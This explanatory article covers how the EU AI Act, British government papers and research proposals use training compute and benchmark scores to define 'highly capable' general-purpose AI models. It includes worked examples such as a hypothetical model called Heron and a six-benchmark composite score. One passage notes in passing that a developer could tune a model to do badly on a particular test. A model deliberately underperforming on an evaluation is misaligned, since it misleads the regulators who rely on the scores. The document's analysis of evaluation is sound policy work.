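# Benchmarks for "highly capable" general-purpose AI models: how test conditions and modality decide what a capability threshold means

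## What "highly capable" means in law, and where benchmarks come in

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. For example, the same large language model behind ChatGPT or Claude can draft a letter, correct a computer program and answer questions about a photograph. Since 2023, several governments have tried to single out the most capable of these models, so that the heavier duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents and guarding the model against theft, fall only on a few leading developers. To do this, lawmakers need a way to identify the most capable models.

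A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. A law could regulate every model that scores above a set threshold on a named benchmark. The European Union's AI Act comes close, since it includes benchmarks among its criteria, but it doesn't specify a benchmark or a score. Most classification so far has relied instead on the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. One reason is that a benchmark score depends not only on the model but also on which tasks the tester chose, whether the model had to work with text, images, speech or video, and how hard the tester tried to draw out its ability.

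### "Frontier AI" and the "very capable foundation model"

The British government adopted the phrase "highly capable" in autumn 2023, when it had to decide what its AI Safety Summit would cover. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit, uses "frontier AI" to mean "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can handle many different kinds of task and match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models".

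That definition sets two conditions, breadth and level of capability. The breadth condition excluded AlphaGo, which plays Go, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The officials called all three powerful but narrow. The level condition compares a model with other models, so the bar rises whenever somebody releases a better one. The paper offers no test for either condition. It hardly needed one, because it set the scope of a meeting, imposed no duties and was not a statement of government policy. A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, describes the models that the definition mainly covered in October 2023 as very large transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models. The government kept the wording when it turned to regulation. Its consultation response,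 *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, has a section on the case for new responsibilities for developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI systems".

The EU faced the same problem when drafting legal duties for AI providers. The European Parliament's version of the AI Act, approved in May 2023, put obligations on all providers of foundation models, then the usual term for large models that others adapt to their own uses. Critics objected that the rules were too vague for the strongest models and too heavy for small companies. In October 2023 the presidency of the Council, which negotiates for the member states, proposed a separate category, the "very capable foundation model". The idea won broad support, but it remained unclear how to identify such a model.

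In *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, a research note for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, Guillem Bas proposed starting from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, and setting the threshold at 10^24. By his count, about ten models from seven organisations exceeded this threshold. A threshold ten times lower would have added about twenty more, including the open-source model BLOOM, whose makers probably could not have afforded to comply with the planned duties.

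Bas also considered benchmarks but advised against adopting them for the time being. He thought that general tests such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, together with a count of the tasks a model can do, arguably gave the most accurate picture of its abilities. But results were hard to compare in a standard way, models soon reached the top of the scale, and a developer could tune a model to do badly on a particular test. He recommended that the law let the regulator introduce benchmarks later. His draft definition therefore refers to "a wide range of high capabilities resulting from a resource-intensive training process" and leaves the European Commission to set the benchmarks and thresholds. The final Act is structured in much the same way.

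### The EU's entry test: which models are general-purpose

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It first distinguishes general-purpose models from other models, then identifies the general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which face stricter rules.

The entry test begins with the definition in Article 3(63), which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition applies whether the developer sells the model, gives it away or offers it over the internet. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

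"Generality" and "competently" are words about ability, and one might expect a test of ability to follow. The Commission chose otherwise. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published that July, it explained that models have too many capabilities and uses for anyone to write a precise list of what a general-purpose model must do. It also wanted conditions that many companies, some of them small, could check easily. So it set what it calls an indicative criterion, with two parts:

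- the training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and
- the model can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text.

FLOP here stands for floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps, such as addition and multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The number of operations used in training is typically proportional to the model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. According to the Commission, developers use about 10^23 operations to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on a large amount of data. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). By that rule, 10^23 operations would train a one-billion-parameter model on roughly 17 trillion tokens.

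The figure is less settled than it looks, since the consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *EU Commission* (2025). In a footnote, the Commission explained the tenfold increase by saying that several of the smaller models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and non-profits, were built only for research, and so did not represent the models the Act should cover.

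The other half of the criterion is modality, the kind of data a model takes in or puts out. The European Commission puts language first because it considers language more versatile than any other modality, since a model can reason in it, hold knowledge in it and exchange messages with people. It counts computer code as text and speech as audio. It said that image and video generators typically have a narrower range of uses but may still qualify, because their flexible output can serve many distinct tasks. The British paper, by contrast, had set aside the image generator DALL·E 3 as narrow. The two disagree about whether making any picture on request is one task or many.

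Only a model's output counts toward the criterion. A model that takes in photographs and answers in writing passes because it produces text.

The criterion also has exceptions that depend on what a model can do. A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and a model that does not meet it is general-purpose if it shows significant generality. One of the Commission's examples is a model that turns speech into text, trained with 10^24 FLOP. It meets both parts of the criterion because it generates text and exceeds the compute threshold, but it falls outside the law if it can only transcribe competently. The same applies to models that only sharpen images or only compose songs. Applying these exceptions requires judging what a borderline model can do, and the guidelines contain no method for this. According to a footnote, the Commission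 may take benchmarks into account for this purpose in the future. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The stricter class: high-impact capabilities

The EU's nearest equivalent to "highly capable" is "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) of the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Like the similarly worded British definition of 2023, it compares a model with its rivals. The Commission therefore concluded in its guidelines that the threshold will move as models improve. Article 3(65) links these capabilities to harm by defining a systemic risk as one that is specific to them and has a significant impact on the EU market through a model's reach or its effects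 on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

A model can enter the class in two ways, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Under Article 51(1)(a), it qualifies if suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", show that it has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

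Article 51(2) makes benchmarks less central than they seem from Article 51(1)(a) alone. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. That threshold is a hundred times the entry figure. Of the models listed in Bas's note, only GPT-4 exceeded it, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Recital 111* page explains why lawmakers chose compute. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties.) Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", given the state of the art when the Act took effect. It calls for an initial threshold that regulators adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. Those benchmarks should be "strong predictors"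 of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Many benchmarks predict how a model will do on similar questions, but predicting its generality and risk as well is much more demanding. The recital doesn't specify how strong the prediction must be.

The Commission can fill the gap through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under authority granted in a law. Article 51(3) provides for such acts to amend the thresholds and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. Until the Commission adopts one, according to the guidelines, a provider must notify it only when a compute threshold is crossed, either the 10^25 figure or a related limit for companies that modify someone else's model. In its general FAQ on the guidelines, the Commission calls the route through Article 51(1)(a) the "compute threshold condition", although the article itself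 is about capabilities.

Suppose a developer finds a more compute-efficient way of training and matches the best models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Read literally, Article 51(1)(a) puts its model in the stricter class as soon as the model has high-impact capabilities. But the developer is below the compute threshold that would oblige it to notify anyone, and there is no official benchmark for deciding whether the model has those capabilities. The Commission would have to notice the model and designate it.

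Luca Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. As of 27 July 2026, the official text still has the original figure.

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 can already use benchmarks to argue that the model nevertheless lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof and, under the guidelines, should submit "actual or forecasted benchmark results", along with details such as the model's size, its input and output modalities and the tools it is likely to use. Developers plan their computing budget before training starts and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will cross the line, so the argument may concern a model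 that does not exist yet. In that case, the only available scores are extrapolations from smaller models. If a model has high-impact capabilities, the Commission will not accept filters or other mitigations as a reason to leave it out of the class.

### Annex XIII and "each modality"

When deciding whether to designate a model under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission must take account of the seven criteria in Annex XIII, listed as points (a) to (g). Holistic AI, a compliance company, reproduces the text on its *Annex XIII* page. Some of the measures are easy to count, such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the amount of compute and the number of registered end-users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market.

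Point (e) covers "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", including the number of tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it has access to. Two models may therefore do equally well on a written test and still differ under point (e) if one only answers questions and the other can browse the web, run programs and complete a job by itself. In its guidance on AI agents, systems in which a model takes long series of actions towards a goal, the European Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for designation.

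Point (d) requires the Commission to consider the model's input and output modalities, with text to text, text to image and "multi-modality" as examples, and "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality". The drafters evidently expected the standard for being among the most advanced to differ between language models and image generators, with a separate threshold for each. The Act sets no such thresholds. The presumption in Article 51(2) uses one compute figure, 10^25, for every kind of model, so an image generator and a language model with the same compute get the same treatment, whatever the state of the art in their fields. Point (d) also doesn't specify how to treat a multimodal model, one that takes in or puts out more than one kind of data. Such a model might be among the most advanced in text but well behind in video, and it is unclear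 whether leading in one modality is enough.

Point (d) ends by mentioning specific types of input and output, "e.g. biological sequences". The United States had already tried a separate threshold for those. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, imposed reporting duties on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

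Outside the EU, laws mostly use compute and company size to decide which models and developers they cover. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it places fuller duties on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea's AI Basic Act applies its safety duties above a level of cumulative training compute set by presidential decree.

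### The working terms, in one example

A compute threshold is convenient because the count stays the same however anyone later uses or tests the model. A benchmark score can change with the test conditions, as an invented example shows.

A benchmark might have 100 questions about train journeys, with one point for each correct arrival time. In one question, a passenger's train leaves at 09:47 and travels for 2 hours and 38 minutes. She waits 25 minutes for a connection, and the second train takes 1 hour and 15 minutes. When does she arrive? A tester asks for only the time, and the model answers 13:05. The tester then asks the same model the same question, but adds a request to work it out step by step. The model writes 12:25, 12:50 and then 14:05, which is correct.

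Now suppose that the tester runs all 100 questions both ways, and the model scores 62 with the bare request and 84 with the request for steps. Suppose also that a regulator has set a capability threshold of 75, the level of measured ability at which a legal duty begins to apply. The same model falls below the threshold in one run and above it in the other.

The difference lies in elicitation, which means everything a tester does to draw out a model's ability. It includes the wording of the request, the tools provided, the number of attempts allowed, and the reasoning budget, which is the amount of working the model may produce before it has to answer. The numbers here are made up, but the effect is real. In its 2023 discussion paper, the UK government noted that encouraging a model to think "step by step" significantly improved its performance on maths and logic problems. Many newer models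 produce such working without being asked, so testers today often have to decide how much of it to allow.

The harness is the software that gives the model its tasks, manages its memory and tools, and collects its answers. A harness could raise our model's score by giving it a calculator, or by letting it check an answer and try again. It could also lower the score, for instance by accepting only "14:05" and marking "five past two" as wrong. The British paper calls such software scaffolds, and notes that better scaffolds can make a system more capable while "leaving the model itself unchanged".

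A tester can change a question's modality, which is the form in which the model receives it. For example, a question about a timetable could present the times as typed text, a photograph of a station board or a recorded announcement. The arithmetic is the same each time, but a model that adds up times perfectly will fail on the photograph if it misreads a 7 as a 1. Its score will then reflect how well it reads images as much as how well it does arithmetic.

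A score's evaluation context is the full list of these conditions (tasks, modality, elicitation and scoring). If a regulator published only the benchmark's name and the number 75, the provider of this model could choose to report the 62.

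## Deciding what the threshold claims: level with the frontier, above a fixed level, or dangerous

Suppose the regulator in the timetable example publishes every test condition, so the model scores 84 and its provider can no longer report 62. The regulator still has to explain what its threshold of 75 means. The threshold is relative if the regulator chose 75 because the best current models score about that, fixed if it chose 75 because it considers any model above that score very able, and hazard-based if it chose 75 because a model at that level could help someone do serious damage. All three kinds of threshold might cover the same models when the rule takes effect, but quite different ones two years later.

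### Level with the frontier

A relative threshold compares a model with other models. The EU's threshold is relative because a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that lawmakers must have meant the most advanced models at any given time, since otherwise they would have named a date for the sake of legal certainty. The Commission later read the text the same way. But the wording doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or how far behind them a model may fall and still qualify.

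Two definitions from outside the law let a model lag the frontier by about a year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses one of them for membership. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged on a range of conventional benchmarks or "high-risk capability assessments". The Forum deliberately made this definition broader than the current state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work.

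Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies. To identify those companies, they defined frontier AI as models or systems whose results across a broad suite of general benchmarks are at most a year behind the best at the time. They see the inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's definition, but smaller differences could also determine whether a model qualifies. A model that only ties with the best model of a year ago meets the auditing definition but not the Forum's, which requires it to do better. A model can also meet the Forum's definition through dangerous abilities alone, because of the "or" in that definition, whereas the auditing definition covers only general abilities.

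The argument for a relative threshold is that people understand the newest and most capable models least. The weakness of such a threshold is that a model can fall below it without changing. A model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's network last year can still do so after rivals overtake it.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the pace of progress also affects which models are covered. Suppose the best score on their suite rises from 60 to 80 in a year. Every model that scores 60 or more is then within a year of the frontier. If the best score rises only from 78 to 80, a model needs at least 78 to qualify, and very few do. If the slowdown lasted, more models would probably qualify again as slower companies caught up. They also accept that a model trained on unusual data might score poorly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous in one field. Their definition excludes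 such a model, but they suggest that a rule could also cover any model that crosses a separate threshold for a particular risk.

### Above a fixed level

A fixed threshold does not change when a rival releases a better model. One way to set it is to use an existing model's score, as Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The enforcement authority would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, and the threshold would stay the same until the authority revised it.

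Another way is to build a scale from the tasks themselves, so that a model's place on it doesn't depend on what its competitors can do. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* does this for the EU's entry test, which separates general-purpose models from the rest. It uses a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels, which grades tasks by how much of an ability they require, in four domains including quantitative and logical reasoning. It then combines the domain scores into one measure of generality.

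Developers can plan around a fixed threshold, and it still covers older models that a relative threshold would drop, but it covers more models every year. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less on several measures. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, any capability that appears at the frontier will therefore probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. A threshold fixed at today's frontier could soon cover models that people run at home.

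That may be wrong, because the models could have become less dangerous since the regulator set the level. Heim and Koessler point out that the risk from a given level of ability also depends on how many attackers there are and how well society has learned to cope. If companies have used similar models to find and fix flaws in the software they maintain, a model that was alarming two years earlier may now do little harm.

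### Able to enable a specific serious harm

A hazard-based threshold depends on whether a model could cause a particular harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists four kinds of harm that providers of systemic risk models must always assess: cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) argues that such harms need their own tests because "high capability" is not the same as "high risk". A model that scores below the leaders on general tests may still have enough knowledge to help with a weapon. The paper is another outside study for the Joint Research Centre and doesn't represent Commission policy.

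He therefore proposed a "dual-trigger" framework that uses capability benchmarks to identify models with great potential impact and safety benchmarks to identify those with a demonstrated tendency to cause particular harms. In his summary, he recommends classifying models on a "combination" of the two, which could mean that a model must meet both conditions. But he also argues that a weaker model can still be dangerous, which implies that either condition should be enough.

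Safety tests are expensive, so Vanschoren would run them in two tiers. Every general-purpose model would take a fairly cheap set of general tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that scored above a minimum, or were intended for a high-risk field such as medicine, would also take detailed tests for weapons, cyber-attacks and the other risks. This saves money but partly undermines the proposal, because a model that had a low general score but was good at dangerous chemistry would normally stop at the first tier, which has no chemistry test. The minimum score would have to be low for the safety trigger to catch the models that Vanschoren is worried about.

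The tests are also unfinished. Vanschoren calls those for cybersecurity quite mature but those for manipulation and loss of control early-stage, and he warns that fixed benchmarks may miss harms nobody foresaw. Many safety benchmarks also measure something other than ability. AI Luminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests how well a model resists prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers, and many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time. A model may pass because it can't produce the answer or because it refuses to, and someone who can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusals. Since the Commission doesn't accept mitigations as a reason to leave a model out of the stricter class, a test that rewards refusals would be a poor guide to which models belong in it.

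Some harms have little to do with exceptional ability. Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposed counting the people who interact directly with a model, because a biased model that millions use can do widespread harm even if it is far from the frontier. Wide reach may be a good reason to regulate such a model, but calling it "highly capable" would be misleading.

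### What a score measures

Under any of these readings, the regulator treats a score as evidence of a capability. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that doing so assumes a theory of what it means to be capable, which evaluators rarely state.

Most benchmarks report the percentage of correct answers. The theory behind this is classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error:

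observed score = true score + error

The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability, and every question counts equally. Item response theory, which many adaptive exams use, instead treats ability as a hidden quantity that makes correct answers more or less likely. In its simplest common form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(aθ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On a question with a = 2 and b = 1, a model with θ = 1 has a 73 per cent chance of answering correctly and a model with θ = 0 has a 27 per cent chance. On a question with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, their chances are 52 and 48 per cent, so a correct answer is only weak evidence of ability. Two models can therefore get the same number of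 questions right and receive different ability estimates.

Another family, cognitive diagnostic models, describes ability as a set of separate skills. In one version, a test-taker needs every relevant skill to solve a problem. This matters for hazards. In an invented example, a cyber-attack involves finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection. Model A succeeds at these steps 95, 95 and 5 per cent of the time, and Model B succeeds at each 65 per cent of the time, so both average 65 per cent. If the steps are independent and the model must do all three, A completes about 5 per cent of attacks and B about 27 per cent. But if the user is a criminal who already knows how to avoid detection, the model only has to do the first two steps, and the figures become 90 per cent for A and 42 per cent for B. Although the averages are equal, which model is more dangerous depends on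 whether the threshold concerns a model acting alone or a model helping a skilled person.

Jo and Wilson add that all these theories came from testing humans and treat mistakes as noise. AI models, however, make systematic mistakes that depend on the question's phrasing, the settings and the surrounding text. When Jo and Wilson applied different theories to the same benchmark results, they got systematically different interpretations. They don't claim that any one theory is best, but the type of threshold limits which theory a regulator can use. A relative threshold needs scores that rank models reliably, a fixed one needs a scale that keeps its meaning over time, and a hazard-based one needs scores that show whether a model has all the skills that a particular harm requires.

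### The model and the system around it

The regulator also has to decide whether it means the capability of a model or of a system. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights (parameters) and source code, and "system" for everything beyond them, such as the interface and calls to other models. They note that there is no agreed boundary between the two. The EU classifies models, and the Frontier Model Forum also defines a frontier model. Brundage and colleagues include systems, and they treat a company as a developer if it significantly extends an existing model, for instance by adding tools.

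The distinction between a model and a system is hard to apply to benchmarks because weights can't be tested alone. Software has to pass them the questions, so every capability "recorded" in an advanced model is the capability of a system. If that capability was measured in a model with a search engine and a code interpreter, and the candidate is tested with neither, the candidate may fall short only because it had fewer tools.

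According to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made after the main training run can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^25 to 4 × 10^25. They conclude that regulators should set thresholds with finished systems such as ChatGPT in mind, because models will end up with the capabilities of those systems.

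### Training compute as the existing substitute

Regulators have mostly avoided these questions by counting training operations. Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for this approach. Models trained with more compute tend to make better predictions, and models that predict better tend to perform better on tasks. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the model. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in computing and one of 10^26 about $70 million.

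An Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform at most about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. To reach 10^25 in ten weeks, a developer would need roughly 5,300 of them running at full speed, and more in practice.

Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark, because a developer using the same training methods can't cut compute without making the model worse. A regulator that relies on tests must prove that a capability is absent, which is difficult when a slightly different prompt might reveal it.

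But Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute is an imperfect guide to prediction error, prediction error to capability, and capability to risk. They would use compute only as an initial filter. A model above the compute threshold would undergo closer testing, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs.

A more capable model does not always take more training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, used to take about 100 times as much compute as the post-training that follows. From about September 2024, new post-training methods taught models to reason at length before answering, and Epoch AI estimates that these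 methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training.

The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark. Epoch AI didn't claim that GPT-5 fell below the EU's threshold, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The case shows that ranking models by compute can put them in the wrong order, but it doesn't show a leading model escaping regulation.

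Reasoning at run time causes a separate problem. A model can give better answers by working longer on each question, but this work happens after training, so it isn't included in the total used in the law.

Even the way to count training compute is open to dispute. One question is whether a small model's total should include the compute that went into a large model that wrote its training data. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 Joint Research Centre study that Heim co-wrote, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the deployed model's weights. They acknowledged that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, but still considered compute the best measure available before release. They advised regulators to use it to find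 the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a particular level of ability, which would make the compute threshold a relative one.

False alarms are tolerable in a filter, because a provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't so capable. Missing a capable model is worse, because no one has to test a model that falls below the threshold.

### One model under every reading

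Heron is a hypothetical general-purpose model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations. It scores 71 on a broad suite of general tests. The best model of a year ago, which has been in wide use since, also scores 71, and today's best scores 84. On a test of cyber-attack skills, Heron scores 63, against 48 for the best of the year-old models and 70 for today's best. The regulator has set a fixed general threshold of 65, and its security experts believe that a model scoring 55 on the cyber test could seriously help an amateur attacker.

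| Rule | Comparison | Is Heron covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU wording, compared with today's best | 71 against 84; 63 against 70 | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | 71 against 71; 63 against 48 | Not on general tests; arguably yes on the cyber test |
| Brundage and colleagues | 71 against 71 | Yes, just |
| Fixed threshold | 71 against 65 | Yes |
| Hazard-based threshold | 63 against 55 | Yes |
| Compute threshold in the EU AI Act | 6 × 10^24 against 10^25 | No |
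| Vanschoren's dual trigger | Low for the frontier, high for cyber | Yes, if it reaches the cyber test |

The Forum's result is arguable because its definition refers to "a range" of tests, and one hazardous field may not count as a range. The auditing definition covers Heron today but may not next month, when the comparison date will have moved forward and the comparison may include a stronger model. Under the two-tier version of the dual trigger, Heron reaches the cyber test if the minimum general score is 70, but if the minimum is 75, it does so only if its developer intends it for a high-risk field.

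Heron is below the compute threshold, so its developer doesn't have to report it, and no one has to run the cyber test that might lead the Commission to designate it. Suppose the developer then lets Heron reason for longer and gives it better tools, and its general score rises to 84. Heron now matches today's best model, as the EU's definition requires, but its training compute is still 6 × 10^24.

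## Choosing tasks and combining scores into one verdict

Heron's general scores of 71 and 84 came from an unnamed suite of tests. A real regulator would have to name the tests and decide how to combine their results into a single yes or no. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre released six outside studies on applying the AI Act to general-purpose models, and two of them set out a full procedure for this.

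One study combines several benchmark scores into one number and compares it with a reference model's result to identify models with high-impact capabilities. The other uses a profile of a model's abilities to determine whether it is general-purpose at all. Both methods are the experts' own proposals, not Commission policy.

### A basket of six benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) begins with criteria for choosing benchmarks. Researchers and companies should already accept the benchmark. A regulator could judge this by signs such as more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' own comparisons. The benchmark should measure general ability or add a skill that the other selected benchmarks don't measure. The best models must not already be at its ceiling. Its questions should be public if providers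 have to test their own models. Running it should require at most about $1,000 and three days' work by one skilled person.

They suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro, a revision of the MMLU exam with ten answer options per question instead of four and fewer errors in the answer key
- GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes each
- MATH-level-5, the hardest of the five levels in a collection of maths problems
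- HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks
- SWE-bench Verified, in which a model works as an agent on problems in real software (50 of its 500 tasks, to save money)
- MLE-bench, in which an agent does machine-learning engineering (the shorter "lite" version)

The criteria conflict. A well-known public benchmark is easy for every provider to run, but its questions are more likely to appear in training data, so a high score may partly reflect memorisation. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep some questions hidden as a check. Popularity is also weak evidence of breadth. Three of the six benchmarks are about programming or machine learning, one is about maths and one is about science, leaving only MMLU-Pro to represent nearly everything else a general-purpose model does.

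The study's worked example is narrower still. It uses only the first four benchmarks, which leaves out the agent tests.

### From four scores to one

Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the scores using principal component analysis. With two benchmarks, each model could be plotted as a dot, with its maths score along the bottom and its science score up the side. Models that are good at one tend to be good at the other, so the dots form a long cloud that slopes upwards. Principal component analysis finds the line that runs along the cloud's greatest length, called the first principal component. A model's position on that line is a single number, and no other straight line would preserve more of the differences between the models. The second component is a line at right angles to the first that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. The procedure is the same for four benchmarks,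 but the plot has four dimensions.

The study applies this to a table of 33 models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025. For each benchmark, it subtracts the average score of all the models (m) and divides by the spread of the scores (s), so that a test with widely scattered results doesn't dominate. The analysis then gives each benchmark a weight (p) that describes the direction of the line. For a model with raw scores x, the result is the sum over the benchmarks of

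p × (x − m) / s

Once the regulator has fixed m, s and p, this simplifies to a formula that any provider can fill in. The provider writes each score as a fraction of 1 and multiplies it by that benchmark's weight, which is 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. It then adds up the four results and subtracts 5.25.

A model with average results on all four tests gets a combined score of zero. After adjustment for the spread of the models' results, each benchmark contributes between 23 and 26 per cent. One extra percentage point on GPQA-diamond is worth as much as 1.65 points on HumanEval, mostly because the models' results on GPQA-diamond are closer together, with a standard deviation of about 15 points against about 24 on HumanEval, so a one-point lead means more.

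Because the weights are so nearly equal, a plain average of the four scores selects the same models as the full formula. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version of the formula that puts every benchmark on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights it either by its share of the first component or by the authority's view of its importance.

The choice of reference model matters much more. As an illustration, the study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99 (0.98 with the rounded weights above). Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach that level. Hobbhahn and colleagues add that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been a more realistic reference. Neither is in the table, but o1-preview, an early version of o1, scores 2.79. If o1-preview were the reference, only it and one other model would qualify.

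Models near the threshold depend on small differences. Mistral Large scores 0.94, and another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would take it past GPT-4o.

The study proposes testing models in three tiers so that weaker models don't need the full set of tests. The percentages it uses are only illustrative. A model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro doesn't have high-impact capabilities and needs no more testing. The second tier requires 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5. Only models that pass both tiers take the remaining tests and get a combined score. GPT-4o passes both, with 73.5, 43.9 and 47.6 per cent on these three tests.

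The tiers also stop strength in one subject from making up for weakness in another, as it can in the combined score. A model with 64 per cent on MMLU-Pro and perfect marks on the other three tests would get a combined score of 3.96, higher than any model in the table, but the first tier would exclude it.

### DeepSeek-R1 in thirty-first place

The most instructive entry in the table, the score for DeepSeek's R1 model, is a mistake. R1 comes thirty-first out of 33 with −2.66, below Llama-2-7b, a small model that Meta released in 2023. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built R1 on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, which comes fifth with 1.83, and trained R1 to work through problems at length before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the first stage of this training allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens.

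Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 constantly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. They call its elicitation "broken" and describe the table as a proof of concept, so the mistake doesn't discredit their method, but it shows what the method would do with a bad test run.

The next table applies the formula to GPT-4o and R1. The last column replaces two of R1's scores with about 84 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 71.5 per cent on GPQA-diamond, the figures usually reported from DeepSeek's own tests.

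| Benchmark and weight | GPT-4o | R1 in the study | R1 with two scores replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 2.60 | 0.735, adds 1.91 | 0.499, adds 1.30 | 0.840, adds 2.18 |
| GPQA-diamond, 3.27 | 0.439, adds 1.44 | 0.071, adds 0.23 | 0.715, adds 2.34 |
| MATH-level-5, 2.30 | 0.476, adds 1.09 | 0.265, adds 0.61 | 0.265, adds 0.61 |
| HumanEval, 1.98 | 0.902, adds 1.79 | 0.226, adds 0.45 | 0.226, adds 0.45 |
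| Constant | −5.25 | −5.25 | −5.25 |
| Total | 0.98 | −2.66 | 0.33 |

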